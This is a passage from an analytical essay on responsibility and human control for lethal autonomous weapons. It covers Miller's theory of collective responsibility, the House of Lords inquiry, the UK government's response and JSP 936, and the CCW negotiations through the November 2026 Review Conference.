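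In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Seumas Miller (2025) assigns responsibility according to how institutions define people's jobs. He denies that unpredictable weapons create a moral responsibility gap, though he allows there may be a legal one. If politicians and commanders deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable, he holds them morally responsible for the harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

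Miller uses "collective responsibility" to mean the joint responsibility of individuals who act together. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study drone pictures, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They are jointly responsible for killing the man, but each also answers for a particular task. The analysts must reach their own judgement about the pictures, and the operator must not fire if doing so would be unlawful. The commander connects the analysts with the operator and so has an individual share of responsibility for the result. Institutions can write such duties into roles and procedures beforehand, then discipline people who fail to meet them or, in serious cases, have them prosecuted.

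Miller's example is easier than the one in the mock inquiry. His drone crew works together on a single strike. An engineer who wrote part of the software years earlier, perhaps for a different use, did not act with the crew in the same obvious sense. Miller also assumes that lethal weapons are unacceptable if no human can approve or override their attacks, so his detailed cases keep a person close to the decision. According to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Human Rights Watch and the group Article 36 still expect gaps in accountability, especially because weapons may behave unpredictably in complex surroundings.

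### Duties beforehand and blame afterwards

Miller separates responsibilities that people have in advance from responsibility for what has already happened. A ministry might, for example, give a testing officer the duty to find out how a weapon behaves near a crowd of refugees. To blame the officer for a death, an inquiry would have to show that the officer had this duty and neglected it without a good excuse, and that the neglect contributed to the death.

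Jayanti and Avin's list is useful for assigning duties in advance. It identifies decisions for which a ministry could make particular people responsible, although the paper itself names only organisations and broad groups such as "operators". The list is much less useful for assigning blame, as the invented case of the convoy showed, because it contains no standard for judging whether someone decided badly. This is awkward because the list came from a mock inquiry that asked experts who should be held accountable after a death.

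Assigning duties in advance can still make later blame fairer. Miller and Schieman both hold people responsible for what they should have known, which depends partly on what others have taught and told them. An engineer trained as Jayanti and Avin recommend has less excuse for missing a legal problem, and the same goes for a commander who has received a written account of how the weapon tends to fail.

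## What became of the idea from 2020 to 2026

### The House of Lords inquiry

A special House of Lords committee spent 2023 on a real inquiry into artificial intelligence in weapon systems, less than three years after Jayanti and Avin published their mock one. It published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December. No death had prompted the inquiry, so the peers examined British policy rather than who should be held accountable. Jayanti and Avin did not report where their 18 experts disagreed, but the committee questioned witnesses in public, several at a time, so anyone can read where those witnesses disagreed.

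Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at CSER, the centre that had published the paper, gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 29 June 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Yusef, who also worked with the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the peers that human decision-making is "littered all the way through the life cycle" of a weapon. People choose the data, label it and set the boundary at which software counts a shape as a target. If they move that boundary slightly, the software may count someone the law protects as a target, or fail to register a child at all. Two people who label data differently can each report 80 per cent accuracy and mean different things by it.

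Yusef also explained that such software classifies an image by calculating a score for each possible class and picking the highest, so it labels a picture of a cat as a dog if "dog" scores 150 and "cat" only 100. She feared that after a strike, people on the ground would say that civilians had died, while the weapon's own record showed a military base. The software would have misclassified the target without making an arithmetic error. Jayanti and Avin wanted designers to provide logs for investigators, but a log of classifications shows only what the software calculated.

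Up to this point her evidence closely matches the paper. But she also said that human decisions along the way are "not necessarily oversight", and asked for a binding law that guarantees oversight when the weapon is in use. Jayanti and Avin count design decisions towards meaningful human control without distinguishing them from oversight.

Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its military Project Maven, retold a story from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A navy pilot on a training flight selected a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system on the aircraft detected a blockage in the tube, switched to another one, and launched a live missile. The designers had decided in advance how the aircraft should handle a blocked tube, but had apparently not thought about training flights. Nolan added that people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always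 right, because the work is boring. Both points support paying attention to early decisions. But she also criticised draft articles that Britain had co-sponsored at the United Nations for expecting commanders to anticipate the damage from attacks whose exact target, time and place they could not choose, a problem that better procurement would not solve.

The witnesses also discussed weapons manufacturers. Yusef quoted an industry figure, Alain Tremblay, who said that restrictions on a weapon are "a client decision". She also reported that Saab's chief executive had said companies were setting their own limits because states had failed to do so. The problem of many hands arises here before any weapon is fired, because the manufacturer leaves the limits to the customer, who may assume that sensible ones are already built in.

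Lord Houghton, a member of the committee, complained that the committee wanted to make progress while witnesses wanted to add complexity. He suggested proceeding cautiously, ruling out weapons whose behaviour people cannot understand or forecast and keeping meaningful human control over the rest. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, argued that only humans can judge whether civilian harm is proportionate. Houghton replied that other experts think a silicon chip can do anything a human can.

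The committee's conclusion was close to the paper's first recommendation. In UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the report, the peers called on the government to embed human control at all stages, "from design to deployment", and said this was particularly important for selecting and attacking targets. This position is better than the paper's complaint about a fixation on targeting, because it covers every stage without treating them all as equally important.

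### The government's reply

The government accepted most of this in February 2024. In the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers committed to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" across a system's full lifecycle. They said this involvement occurs at the many points where authorised and suitably qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit what a system does. Some of those people work far from the unit that deploys the system. The ministers' description could be a definition of an intervention point, except that it doesn't mention ethics.

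The reply groups the controls by when people apply them:

- before use, through policy, risk management, testing and operator training;
- during use, through targeting procedures, limits on the system's parameters, monitoring and management of the battlespace;
- after use, through reports, investigations and updates to the system.

This list is much shorter than Jayanti and Avin's 27 points, but it includes the setting of parameters, which they omit. It also allows for different circumstances. The government suggested that a fast air-defence system or an engagement at sea might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would.

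There is little sign that ministers took the idea from the paper. They credited the lifecycle approach to Britain's own working papers of 2018 and 2020 for the UN expert group. Jayanti and Avin had quoted the 2018 paper, so the government was already committed to the idea when they wrote. Yusef did not mention their paper in her evidence either, although the committee had met researchers from the centre a few days earlier. The paper appears to have few citations elsewhere, and the most visible later interest was the centre's own reprint in 2024.

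### Why the government would not define the weapons

The peers had also asked for a definition of autonomous weapons. They proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if it met the usual test of choosing and attacking targets alone once activated, and "partially" autonomous if it had some autonomy in functions such as identifying or engaging targets. The government refused because it feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the first step towards a ban, which would harm British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine and potential adversaries ignored such limits.

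Its other reason drew on the lifecycle idea. Ministers argued that the proposed definitions were based on what a system could do in one part of its life, "regardless of the controls that might be applied" at other points. A ban using such a definition could cover a weapon that never acts autonomously in practice, only because its software could allow it to.

This view has some merit. A ship's air-defence gun may be able to fire at anything with the right radar signature, but its crew decides when to switch it on and watches it while it runs. Civilians' safety depends partly on the software but mostly on these arrangements, so the gun can't be judged by its software alone.

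But if control may come at any stage, a ministry can answer a complaint about weak supervision by pointing to thorough testing, and a complaint about testing by pointing to careful commanders. To use the lifecycle as a standard, the government would have to name controls that every weapon must have. It only required that use be lawful and ethical. Yusef had raised this problem when she asked who decides what is "context-appropriate", how they measure it and who can check.

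The fear that defining autonomous weapons leads to a ban is also less well founded than it looks. The United States has defined them for years and still opposes binding rules on them. The peers wanted to prohibit systems that could not comply with humanitarian law, and compliance depends on the whole arrangement, not on autonomy alone. Britain had also endorsed draft articles abroad in 2023 that, according to Enemark, opened with a description of autonomous weapons much like the American and Red Cross definitions.

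Campaigners want controls throughout the lifecycle in addition to limits on the weapon, while the government offered those controls as a reason not to accept new limits. The government's objection works against a ban that rests only on a definition, but not against having a definition. With one, Parliament would at least know which weapons are supposed to receive these controls.

### JSP 936

The government's reply also announced a directive to turn the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI into procedure. The ministry published it in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which applies across the armed forces and the ministry's civilian staff. Ministers had promised that it would set out who is accountable, which processes teams must follow and how they report, as part of an effort to build the principles into each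 stage of a system's life. JSP 936 requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their organisation applies the principles.

In Jayanti and Avin's account no one is in charge, and these officers partly make up for that. However, each officer looks after the AI in a whole organisation rather than following one weapon from the first request to the last mission, and a weapon passes through several organisations on the way.

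The paper had recommended training in law and ethics for everyone who works on autonomous weapons. The government agreed that operators and their commanders need proper training, including in legal compliance, but said an operator need not know as much about the technology as a software engineer. It was considering a separate trade of "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular re-certification. It also wanted people at all levels, including procurement officers, to understand what AI can and cannot do. This falls short of teaching engineers the law of armed conflict, the more interesting half of the recommendation.

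British policy does least for the paper's third recommendation, that developers should work out which design choices are political and who should take part in them. The ministry has had an AI ethics panel since 2021, with members from defence, academia, industry and civil society. By early 2024 it had met six times, and at one meeting it considered how three research projects had applied the principles. The peers found the ministry less open than it claimed and asked for the panel's minutes. The government promised to publish them, but said that defence does not usually consult the general public. Experts may therefore debate how much risk a weapon should impose on civilians, but people outside the ministry have little chance to influence the answer.

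A policy on AI also fails to cover autonomous weapons that work without AI. Nolan had warned the committee about this gap, saying that a weapon can choose targets with quite simple sensors and that what engineers count as AI changes every decade or so.

### From human control to human command

The idea of early responsibility gained prominent support outside Britain. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, and the Dutch government then launched a Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The commission called its 2025 report *Responsible by Design*, which matches the paper's preference for building responsibility into a system from the start instead of searching for it after something has gone wrong.

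*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites the commission's report for the view that people should consider a commander's intent throughout the life of an AI system, so that it is clear who answers for each use. Its own, more radical proposal is to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command".

Hepworth and colleagues borrow the idea from mission command, a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army. A commander explains an operation's purpose, required result and limits, then lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine be one of those subordinates. They argue that an enemy can jam the radio link on which close supervision depends, and that requiring a human to approve each step sacrifices the speed for which the army bought the machine. A 2023 paper by Devitt modelled an earlier version of the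 idea on the instructions that patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves. In that version, a commander would decide beforehand what the weapon may do in a range of situations.

This makes decisions before the attack very important, and Hepworth and colleagues do call for safeguards in design, testing, deployment and operation. The problem is the comparison with a human subordinate. A lieutenant who exceeds orders can explain why and can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines cannot meet one of the main principles of mission command, mutual trust, and can only partly meet several others, including understanding and disciplined initiative. If so, a commander who delegates to a machine remains responsible without much of what makes delegation reasonable.

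They also dismiss the responsibility gap because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. That is true, but it does not answer Sparrow's question of whether it would be fair to blame the people in the chain.

In their survey of the literature, they draw on Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020) to identify four elements common to definitions of meaningful human control. One is a framework of accountability for the whole lifecycle, from concept to decommissioning. Roff and Moyes, whose broad view of control was Jayanti and Avin's starting point, were therefore not alone in holding it.

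### The draft text in Geneva

The GGE, the expert group that conducts the UN talks, received a new mandate in 2023 to formulate elements of an "instrument" without prejudging whether it would be legally binding. By then its members increasingly spoke of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have states ensure such judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of autonomous weapons.

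Several of its measures apply before anyone uses the weapon and correspond closely to points in Jayanti and Avin's list. States would test weapons in realistic simulations of operational use. They would guide and train operators and those in the chain of command to understand what the weapon can do and where it fails, and would try to prevent unintended bias, including in data sets. The paper's performance feedback stage has no obvious counterpart among these measures.

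Under the draft, states would also review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Yusef had asked the peers when a weapon that updates itself in the field stops being the one that lawyers reviewed. The British government had accepted that "material changes" might call for another review, but set no threshold. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign, wanted the GGE to delete "significant", because a government could use the word to avoid a review. Without it, though, lawyers might have to examine every minor software fix. A published threshold would help more than either keeping or deleting the word.

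The campaign also argued that a binding instrument should make all the measures to prevent harm legal requirements. In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but insisted that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon. The campaign and the government use the same phrase but disagree about what it implies.

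Even the position of a clause mattered. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1* describes how the chair moved human judgement and control from the part of the draft on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move appears to make control a new duty, whereas Britain had told the peers that its own commitment derives from existing international law.

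The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair later told delegates. The wording had changed again, to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Governments could still disagree about whether the wording obliged them to do anything. Turkey put on record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. United Nations transcripts record the statements by the chair, Greece and Turkey.

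### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed turning the agreed elements into law. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol to the CCW. The treaty's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide on the proposal. That week, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

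Reuters (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Under the consensus rule, the majority could not outvote the opponents. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the majority retreated. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral observer. At the start of the week, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support. By Friday the protocol had become a "framework protocol", and later that night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced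 "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

States therefore agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus by 2028, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, because the Group already had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument of undecided status, and after three years it has a similar mandate with a later deadline. Testing, training and control across the lifecycle may well remain in the final text, because they are among the measures that governments find easiest to accept, and even a government that opposes any ban can agree to train its operators.

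Britain was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, and Løvold does not mention it in his account of the final night. In its last full statement to Parliament on the question, the 2024 reply, the British government said that existing law was effective and that the GGE was the most appropriate place for further talks. The outcome in Geneva does not require it to change either view.

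Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty must now seek one outside the CCW. In 2023, Lord Hamilton asked the witnesses whether a treaty without Russia could be viable. Yusef said it could, because states make law to set a standard, including for parties that do not yet exist, and because they cannot accuse anyone of breaking a rule they never made.
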